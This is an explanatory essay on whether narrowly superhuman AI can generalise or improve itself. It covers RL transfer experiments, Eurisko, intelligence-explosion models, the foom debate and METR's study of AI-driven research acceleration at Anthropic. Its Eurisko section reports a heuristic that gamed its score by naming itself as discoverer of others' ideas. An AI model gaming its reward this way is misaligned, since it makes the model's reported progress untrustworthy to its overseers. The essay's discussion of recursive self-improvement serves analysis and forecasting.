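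Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in a school mathematics set, the base model had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning. They also found that the base model already had a reasonable probability of writing the trained models' solutions. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities, but in Huan and colleagues' results the same method damaged a model's other skills.

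Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with their GURU models and got mixed results. On AIME, the smaller base model overtook its trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the larger base model never did. On zebra puzzles, both trained models stayed ahead of their base models throughout, which suggests that training added some ability where the original text had provided little practice. The results also depended on how much randomness the researchers allowed in the model's choice of words, so they advise caution about using the test to measure the limits of what a model can do.

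They also cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which longer reinforcement learning produced strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, mainly in domains where it started out weak. The 2026 results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fit the same pattern: performance over many attempts fell in mathematics, while performance on the unfamiliar BoxNet task improved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes Yue and colleagues in its title and credits a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, with taking models beyond the base.

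Outside language models, reinforcement learning has produced new knowledge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects examples, including AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which went against centuries of conventional play and which professionals have since studied. The paper concludes that training driven by rewards does more than reproduce known play more efficiently. This is consistent with the claim by Yue and colleagues, which concerns the much shorter training that language models had received by 2025. That training started from a model that had already learned human habits, and it did little to push the model away from them.

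The evidence now suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how well the pretraining text covered a domain. If the coverage was thorough, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Training can add skill in a poorly covered domain, but it has to be training in that domain. Both findings count against the idea that a narrow skill spreads far by itself.

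Most of these experiments used Qwen models, so some of the transfer may be peculiar to Qwen. Cheng and colleagues mention studies in which Qwen's mathematics improved even when the rewards were random or wrong, an effect that was much weaker in other model families. Drawing out what a base model could already do is also less of a limitation than it sounds. If a base model could have produced the proofs of 2026 in one attempt out of many billions, training that made them findable in a few hours was as useful as adding a new ability.

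### Why progress stays uneven

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, gives a different reason to doubt that skill spreads across domains. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written before the mathematical results of 2026, he argues that AI companies solve domains when they focus on them, "not really by accident". Companies treat popular benchmarks as targets. They can't train on the test questions, but they pay up to millions of dollars for new data that look practically identical. Because companies work on each benchmark separately, a sharp rise in several scores at once may be mistaken for a rise in one general ability.

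This is Ngo's task-based route within a single model. Lambert does allow for some transfer. When his team added a small set of made-up instruction-following examples to a model's training, the model also got better at mathematics. He regards this as a lucky find rather than something researchers can plan on.

He also thought language models were unlikely to become superhuman the way AlphaGo did, because the systems that have most surpassed people learned in environments where their domain was the "entire world". A Go program needs to know only about the board, but real work is rarely so self-contained. He saw no sign that reinforcement learning in a narrow domain was making language models far stronger than any person. The proofs of 2026 look like such a sign, at least for finding arguments. But mathematics is the subject most like Go, so it is where his reasoning would predict an exception.

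The opposing view is that skills do transfer between domains in language models, because the base model is broad, and that these models therefore differ in kind from a program like KataGo. The experiments support a modest version of this view. Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved the models' performance in programming and science, which training on Go would not have done. Most of their breadth, however, came earlier, from learning to predict text on every subject. So a language model that is superhuman at mathematics may well be good at law, but mostly because it was also trained on a great deal of legal text.

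### Is specialisation the better aim?

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that capability is uneven and see nothing wrong with that. They want researchers to give up general intelligence as a goal and pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define as the capacity to learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills.

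Their case against general systems rests partly on negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another because the tasks compete for its capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights. They doubt that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would match a specialist at either task. They think developers who build models that send each query to a specialised part of the network are conceding the problem.

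The GURU experiment is some evidence against the case for specialisation, since one model handled six domains with little interference, though Cheng and colleagues warn that this might change with more domains. AlphaFold supports specialisation, but mathematics so far does not, since the model that reached olympiad gold in 2025 was a general-purpose language model. Even a system made of many specialists seems to me to be general for the person using it, if it sends each problem to the right specialist.

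Goldfeder and colleagues also maintain that people aren't general. They report an objection from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which Elon Musk endorsed, that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. They reply that all three are limited in practice, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but to judge whether skill carries over between domains, it matters more that one human brain can learn chess, law and plumbing in only years each, which no system like AlphaZero comes close to doing.

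Their proposed measure has a weakness that Chollet's definition avoids. If it counts speed of learning in hours, developers can increase that speed by adding hardware, just as they can increase skill. According to DeepMind's first report, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. It needed millions of games to do so, and could play them that quickly because it had thousands of chips. More chips don't reduce the amount of experience a system needs, and by that measure AlphaZero is a slow learner.

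Computing power could make up for a lack of transfer between domains. With enough hardware, a general algorithm might become superhuman in one domain after another, so quickly that the user hardly notices the separate training runs. This would still work only in domains with a good verifier and fast practice, and somebody would have to set up the training for each one.

The controlled experiments on transfer used models with at most 32 billion weights, none of which was superhuman at the subject it practised. A company whose model proves new theorems could run a more informative experiment by testing the model on law, biology and planning problems it had never practised, both before and after its mathematical training. Testing it on AI research would also be worthwhile, because a model that improved at AI research might be able to set up the training for other domains itself.

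## Could a narrowly superhuman system improve itself into a general one?

A program that gets better at chess does not get better at designing chess programs. Designing them takes programming, statistics and judgment about which experiments are worth running, and Stockfish has none of these. Its skill helps its developers a little, because they can train new networks on the evaluations of strong engines, but people still have to think of the changes. Similarly, AlphaFold could predict every protein structure perfectly and still be no use to an engineer building its successor.

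### What self-play leaves alone

AlphaGo Zero rose from random play to superhuman strength without human games, but it never rewrote its own program. Training changed its weights, while the number of layers, the search formula and the training rule stayed as DeepMind's researchers had written them. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* nevertheless uses it to introduce I. J. Good's idea of a machine that rewrites itself into ever more intelligent versions.

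Genewein and colleagues call these two kinds of improvement "genetic" and "memetic". Genetic improvement changes a system's design, such as its code or chips. Memetic improvement works through data that a system produces and later learns from, much as people pass on knowledge in books. They class AlphaZero's progress as memetic, with its design held fixed.

In self-play, each improvement helps produce the next, but only up to a limit. In the experiments with Hex, programs improved until they played perfectly and had nothing left to learn. In a larger game, a network of fixed size will probably level off before reaching perfect play. However long self-play continues, it produces information about only one game.

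### Eurisko

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built Eurisko, a program that could change its own methods. It grew out of his earlier program AM, which explored elementary mathematics by following heuristics, or rules of thumb, about which ideas were worth investigating. AM found many useful concepts but then stopped finding new ones. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too.

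Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program, Eurisko, that stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, so it could use heuristics to inspect, alter and combine other heuristics. It also scored every concept's usefulness from 0 to 1,000 and adjusted the scores with experience.

Eurisko's best-known success came in the war game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand. Eurisko then spent over a thousand hours of computing time designing fleets and simulating battles. It found, for instance, that enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, so it lowered the guns' score. Its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. The journalist George Johnson adds that the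 program had "some help" from Lenat.

Eurisko was less successful at improving itself. Lenat let it modify the code that controlled its own activity, and he reports that this "has always resulted in bugs". One heuristic earned a very high score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable ideas. In the fleet game, the program eventually ran out of things to try. No runaway growth followed, and in 1984 Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand.

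He attributed the difficulty to notation. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short program in the language Lisp, and made new concepts through small changes to the code, such as replacing "set" with "list". Because Lisp is so close to mathematics, the altered program often defined another meaningful concept. Heuristics were much longer, some over a page, and the same kind of change nearly always ruined them. Suppose, for illustration, that each line has a 90% chance of still making sense after a change. All the lines of a three-line program would then make sense 73% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a 60-line program.

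Lenat got better results by splitting each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko itself added about one new kind of part for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat and Brown conclude that the choice of representation is crucial to discovery. If so, much of AM's apparent talent came from Lisp, which people had designed. AM's success also made further progress harder, because its concepts grew longer as it built on them and fewer changes to them made sense.

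Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalls that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. Haase, however, credits Lenat with trying to explain them through Eurisko, when most AI projects were dropped.

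All this is weak evidence about today's systems. Language models can edit a page of code without breaking it, so the obstacle Lenat faced is mostly gone. A more lasting obstacle, suggested by the heuristic that recorded itself as the source of other discoveries, is that a system that changes itself needs a reliable way to tell whether the change was an improvement.

### Good's argument and its exception

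Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of better machines. A narrow system doesn't meet that condition, but one that was superhuman only at AI research could still begin the process, even if it couldn't play chess or practise law. It wouldn't need the skills of the machines it designed, just as AlphaGo's designers didn't need to play Go as well as AlphaGo.

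The argument also assumes that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine 50% better by some measure, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on. Every machine then designs a better one, but none is more than about 2.4 times as good as the original.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks AI research is a poor fit for a narrow system. Some parts of the work are easy to check, such as lowering a model's error or getting the chips to process more text, but he doesn't think these parts limit progress. Much of the rest consists of exploring data and starting expensive training runs on a hunch.

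A commenter on his post argues that he has misread *AI 2027*, the forecast he criticises. In that forecast, AI that automates only the programming speeds up research about fivefold (the commenter expects threefold). The larger gains begin when AI matches the best researchers at the whole job, including their hunches. The two therefore disagree less than it seems. Their remaining disagreement is about how soon a system can learn the parts of research that are hard to score.

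Where results are easy to score, AI systems have already helped improve the models they are built on. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs and automatic tests score them. Genewein and colleagues call such systems a concrete form of algorithmic self-improvement. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations used to train Gemini, the model that writes its proposals, which shortened Gemini's training by about 1%. This is a feedback loop, but the gain is far too small to count as an intelligence explosion.

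Building a general successor requires much broader tests. A system that tries out new designs must test whether each one is better at law, medicine and management. If its tests cover only mathematics, it will produce designs that are better at mathematics. Genewein and colleagues consider this Evaluation Problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that avoids bad changes by accepting only those it has proved to be improvements. But it needs a complete description of itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what it can prove.

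### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether a single AI project could suddenly race ahead of the rest of the world, which Yudkowsky called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the new Go program was evidence for his side.

Yudkowsky described Hanson's position as holding that AI becomes capable mainly by accumulating knowledge and combining many specialised components from different companies, which should keep progress gradual and spread out. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better without it. A single laboratory built it, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in an even game to being far better than all of them, without any machine redesigning itself.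 Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not general and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But he argued that if knowledge and components were the great obstacles to rapid progress, they should have been obstacles in Go too.

Hanson replied in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* (2017) that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that are superhuman at particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression predicts many things better than human judgement, but none of these tools brought general intelligence close. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but doubted that it was the last one needed for general intelligence, or anywhere near the last.

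The answer depends mainly on how many such tools general intelligence requires. If it requires two or three, whoever finds the last one might gain a large lead, but if it requires hundreds, each discovery advances the field only a little. We can't tell from AlphaGo Zero which is true, because Go is one task and needed only one set of tools.

Language models have since provided better but mixed evidence. One fairly simple architecture now handles law, programming and poetry, which suggests a shorter list of tools than Hanson had in mind. But the models got their breadth from an enormous store of accumulated human knowledge in writing, which AlphaGo Zero did without. The leading companies have also stayed close to one another in capability. The rapid progress in Go shows how fast a system can improve when the rules supply all the information it needs, but few other domains are like that.

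### General ability from many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described how the world could acquire general AI capability without any single general system. Companies would develop separate services for tasks such as translating documents, designing circuits and planning deliveries. Some services would develop new services, so a customer with an unfamiliar task could have a system built for it. Together the services could cover nearly everything people want done, and recursive improvement would happen across the whole development process rather than inside one agent.

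Combining the services is hard because their errors accumulate. If a job passes through 20 services and each does its part properly 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 82% of the time. Something also has to divide the job sensibly, which takes a broad understanding of it. And the service that develops other services is an AI researcher, so Drexler's route depends on the same exception as Good's argument.

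Specialisation could speed up the process, because a group that divides its work well frees resources it can use to grow. Genewein and colleagues count this as a third, "cooperative" kind of self-improvement, but they note that specialisation in today's groups of AI agents is often superficial. The agents tend to be one general model with different instructions, and they gain mostly by working in parallel. Developers have so far found it easier to give a general model a narrow job than to build general ability from narrow models.

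### Narrow systems as teachers

A narrow system could also produce training data for a general one. Human writing contains no examples of reasoning far beyond the human level, so a model that learns only from it may imitate experts extremely quickly and reliably without becoming much cleverer than they are. A superhuman theorem prover could supply millions of proofs that no person would have found, and a language model could learn from them along with ordinary text.

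Without such help, a general model would have to write its own advanced training text, and the computation required might rise steeply. Suppose a model that is k times as capable needs k times as many weights and, in line with the Chinchilla results, k times as much text. If each word of that text also takes k times as much computation to write, the whole text takes k² times as much, so doubling the capability quadruples the computation. If the available computing power only doubles with each generation of models, each generation takes twice as long as the last. These proportions are guesses, but they show how a system could keep improving itself at a slowing pace.

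A verifier makes training material much easier to produce, because a system can write a thousand bad proofs for every good one and discard the bad ones. That helps in mathematics, programming and simulated environments. It isn't clear that these areas cover enough of what a general system needs to know, and in the experiments on transfer, mathematical training mostly helped with subjects that resemble mathematics.

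Simulators also limit what a program can discover. Lenat pointed out that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but could never arrive at Einstein's.

### When does improvement speed up?

If AI systems take over all of AI research, whether progress explodes depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines this question assuming a fixed stock of chips, so all progress has to come from better software.

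In the simplest version, one artificial researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers and four researchers need 4½ months for the 18, so progress slows down. If the three doublings instead take 2, 3 and 4½ papers, they last 2 months, 1½ months and a little over 1 month, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the number of papers each doubling takes.

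Forethought expresses this balance as a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If A is efficiency and R is the total effort so far, then

A ∝ R^r.

Each doubling of A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the number of artificial researchers has doubled. Each doubling therefore takes

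2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last. The table applies the formula to ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, on the assumption that the first takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | About 4½ years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | About 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | Under 3 months |

When r is above 1, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time. In reality, r would fall as the software approached physical limits. Progress can also be rapid for a while when r is below 1. At 0.7, the first five doublings take about ten months and multiply efficiency by 32.

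The starting pace of one month is a rough guess. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that a huge AI workforce might cut this to a month or two. The chips that train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years that number could reach many millions. But the first systems to match human researchers might need far longer to do the same work. If each needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

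### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing past efficiency gains with the growth of human effort. The best data are for image recognition, where Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and got a median of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles.

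For computer chess the figure is 0.8, so even if a chess program could do its own programming, each doubling would take about 19% longer than the last.

Forethought raises the estimate of r for AI as a whole to between 1 and 4, because the image-recognition figure leaves out improvements made after the main training and doesn't fully count new abilities, as opposed to old ones at lower cost. Correcting either problem could plausibly double r. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and its scenario holds computing power fixed.

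At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2, each takes about 30% less time than the last, so the final range includes both a slowdown and an explosion. The evidence for the adjustments is also weak relative to their size. Forethought concludes that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under its assumptions, but that nobody can be confident either way.

### The objection from fixed computing power

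Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If much of the past progress came from growing computing power, a million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments on.

Forethought replies that more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did before training GPT-4. Artificial researchers with plenty of time to think could fix bugs before running experiments, choose better experiments and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also concentrate on improvements that need few chips, such as better prompts and tools.

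To see how much depends on this reply, suppose research output in the model grows only as the number of researchers to the power a, because experiments are a bottleneck. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if r is greater than 1/a. If a is ½, r has to exceed 2, the top of Forethought's range. Reducing the compute each experiment needs moves a back towards 1, but only if the useful experiments stay the same size. If researchers can learn what they need only from models as large as the chips allow, they will use efficiency gains to run bigger experiments rather than more of them.

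In 2025, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether researchers could replace computing power. They found that researchers could readily do so in one version of their analysis, but not in the other, which took account of the growing size of the leading models.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. This strengthens the objection, because the part of the measured progress that comes from this growth would stop if the stock of chips were fixed.

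### Waiting for training runs, and running out of ideas

Training a leading model can take months, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the training run. If every generation needed a three-month run, there could be at most four generations a year, whatever the value of r.

But developers choose how long to train. In Forethought's example, a developer could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to make the model ten times larger and the run three times shorter. If the first run took three months and each later run were 30% shorter than the one before, all the runs together would take no more than ten months. On this view, training time would delay an explosion without preventing it. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious. They expect that even very fast digital researchers would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and they note that manufacturing better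 chips can't speed up without limit.

r already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so this difficulty counts against an explosion only if it grows fast enough. Genewein and colleagues reply that even the 18-fold rise since the 1970s in the number of researchers needed for chip progress is small by the standards of software. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This is a good answer for the real world, where companies keep buying chips, but it doesn't apply to Forethought's scenario, in which companies stop buying them.

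Nobody knows how far software can improve before r falls below 1. Forethought doubts that the limit lies just above the human level. Humans are presumably the first animals clever enough to do science rather than the cleverest possible. Training the first automated researchers will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which suggests that their learning could become much more efficient.

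### How narrow could the first system be?

The model is of little use for predicting whether a narrow system would become a general one. Its simplest version tracks only the number of copies, and making more copies of a system that can only do AI research doesn't give it other abilities. To produce a general successor, the copies would have to aim for one, and they would need tests and data for every ability it was meant to have. Some of that data, such as the results of drug trials, comes slowly no matter how many researchers there are.

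The system Forethought starts from is already fairly broad, since it is assumed to be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. It would have to read papers, write and repair large programs, plan experiments, interpret ambiguous results and decide what to try next. If it could do only 90% of the work, people would still have to do the other 10%, so research could go at most ten times as fast even if the system did its part instantly.

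## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI companies now use AI for much of the work of building AI. It is harder to tell how much faster this makes them, because they are also buying more chips, hiring more people and finding new methods. The speedup is clearest in small tasks where a machine can measure the result.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already helped to train Gemini faster. Alexander Novikov and colleagues described the system, a form of evolutionary search, in 2025. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that runs and scores the program. AlphaEvolve selects some of the best versions so far and prompts a Gemini model to improve on them. It then tests the new version, stores it with its score, and repeats the process.

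Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve Google's own computing systems. In Google's data centres, a machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are idle, so it can't take another job. AlphaEvolve proposed new formulas for assigning jobs to machines, and a simulator scored them on past workloads. The best one recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit planned for one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers then checked the change.

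The 1% cut in Gemini's training time came from speeding up matrix multiplication. A chip has to split very large matrices into blocks, and the best way to split them depends on their shape. AlphaEvolve found rules for choosing the blocks that made this step 23% faster on average, and it took days to do work that takes engineers months. Since the overall saving was only 1%, the step must have taken about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than about 5%.

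Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each cycle of the feedback loop takes months. If every generation of models made the next one 1% cheaper to train, halving the cost would take about 70 generations.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic's figures for its whole research effort are much larger, but they are self-reported and unaudited, and the company published them days after filing to go public. *When AI builds itself* puts code output per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 at eight times its earlier level, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopts, and that its success rate on the hardest, least clearly specified coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In another of Anthropic's tests, each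 new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. According to Anthropic, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out, people still supervise the work that Claude leads. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

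OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and OpenAI reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully.

Staff opinion is weaker evidence than any of these figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, up from about half that a few months earlier with an older model. In April, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold gain very unlikely. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that such a gain would mean AI helped Anthropic as much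 as having staff who, without AI, did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking.

AI can make some tasks twelve times as fast while speeding up the whole job much less. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go about twice as fast.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 at the company's invitation and published its findings on 5 November.

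METR had far more data than outsiders normally see. According to the account that thezvi quotes, Anthropic shared benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, internal surveys and forecasts. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

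METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of successive Anthropic models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its model Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference between the two estimates to these newer models.

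*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for the speedup, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Rodriguez adds that nearly all of METR's variations came out at around two. METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

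The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This fits poorly with the idea that AI is speeding up research everywhere, because Anthropic's rivals also have strong coding models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

### How METR explains the speed-up

Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but this alone can't explain an acceleration in scores. If the index behaves like the ratings in the board-game experiments, steady exponential growth in compute raises scores at a constant rate. For scores to rise faster, compute would have to start growing faster. METR, which had Anthropic's figures for training compute, says it is confident that no such change caused the acceleration.

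Compute may still account for much of the underlying progress. If growth in compute produced half of the old pace and its contribution stayed the same, progress from everything else would have to triple for the total pace to double. METR's finding also concerns only the compute used to train models. AI assistants run on chips too, so a company that relies on them is doing part of its research with inference compute.

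METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says that new data, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. The timing is also consistent with AI being the cause, since the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One Anthropic researcher said promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

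On a simple reading, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Anthropic's staff told METR that most of that help is assistance with work that people direct, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He cited METR's conclusion that AI working on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

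METR also looked for shortages of data, chips or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, and they did. Readers can see the 1.9 figure and how it changes under other assumptions, but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, the analysis of possible obstacles, or Anthropic's forecasts for its next models.

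Anthropic says publishing the missing details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and it would be a bad result for a study meant to warn of rapid progress. But without those details, the public has to rely on METR's judgement for the most important conclusion, that AI is the main cause. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should.

METR at least has a record of criticising Anthropic's evidence. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of the company's risk reports provided little information because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR was equally dismissive of the poll behind the twelvefold figure.

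### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one year. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even more acceleration if it continues.

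In August Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, lean towards thinking it had not.

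On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on its current models, and did not say how much acceleration it expects. Five days earlier, McCandlish had promised a report with the company's own analysis, and Anthropic said in the filing that more reports would follow.

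A claim of rapid progress calls for caution because investors might welcome it. But the threshold also commits Anthropic to expensive security and monitoring work, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The harder problem is that the policy measures the doubling against both Anthropic's past pace and the pace it would expect today without much help from AI. By the rough arithmetic above, METR's figures put the current pace at nearly 2 times the first baseline but only about 1.6 times the second.

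### Other explanations for the same scores

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but reads them differently. Rodriguez reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the index used to rise by 10 points a year and has now risen by 19. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the remaining 14 amount to 1.4 times the old pace, which is Ord's estimate. (It matches the figure for all developers only by coincidence.)

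METR's finding about training compute doesn't necessarily rule this out, because compute can grow in large steps even if its average growth rate is steady. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested that Mythos Preview's lead might come from its size and be temporary, but found no reliable estimate of the model's training compute. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were just the part Anthropic let it publish. He may be right, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can use the unpublished evidence to settle the question.

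In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more troublesome alternative, that Anthropic may simply have learned to do large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. If AI assistance had brought a new acceleration on top of the one from reasoning models, the best models should now be improving at about four times the original pace. Instead, each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two.

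This explanation would account for the lower figure when METR includes other developers. It also weakens the argument based on how long the speed-up has lasted, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too, and its coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to be the cause. A check by the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who used public data to test whether Anthropic's speed-up might be an illusion, counts against this explanation. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it.

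Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, questions whether benchmark scores describe real work, because benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong and real research is messier. He looks instead at the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems can complete with 80% success in the company's own research, measured by the time a person would need. Between June and October, that length grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's benchmark results implied. Rodriguez, by contrast, calculates that Anthropic's research speed-up is a few months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast.

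Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because Anthropic has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so his evidence can't refute METR's claim about the company. It does show that a faster rise in test scores need not mean that AI can handle much longer pieces of real work. Test scores can also understate progress. METR notes that the rise in mathematics test scores has not sped up much, even though models have begun to prove famous conjectures.

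### What each side expects next

A single speed-up can't show whether the process is self-reinforcing, because a very good tool might double the pace of research once without accelerating it further.

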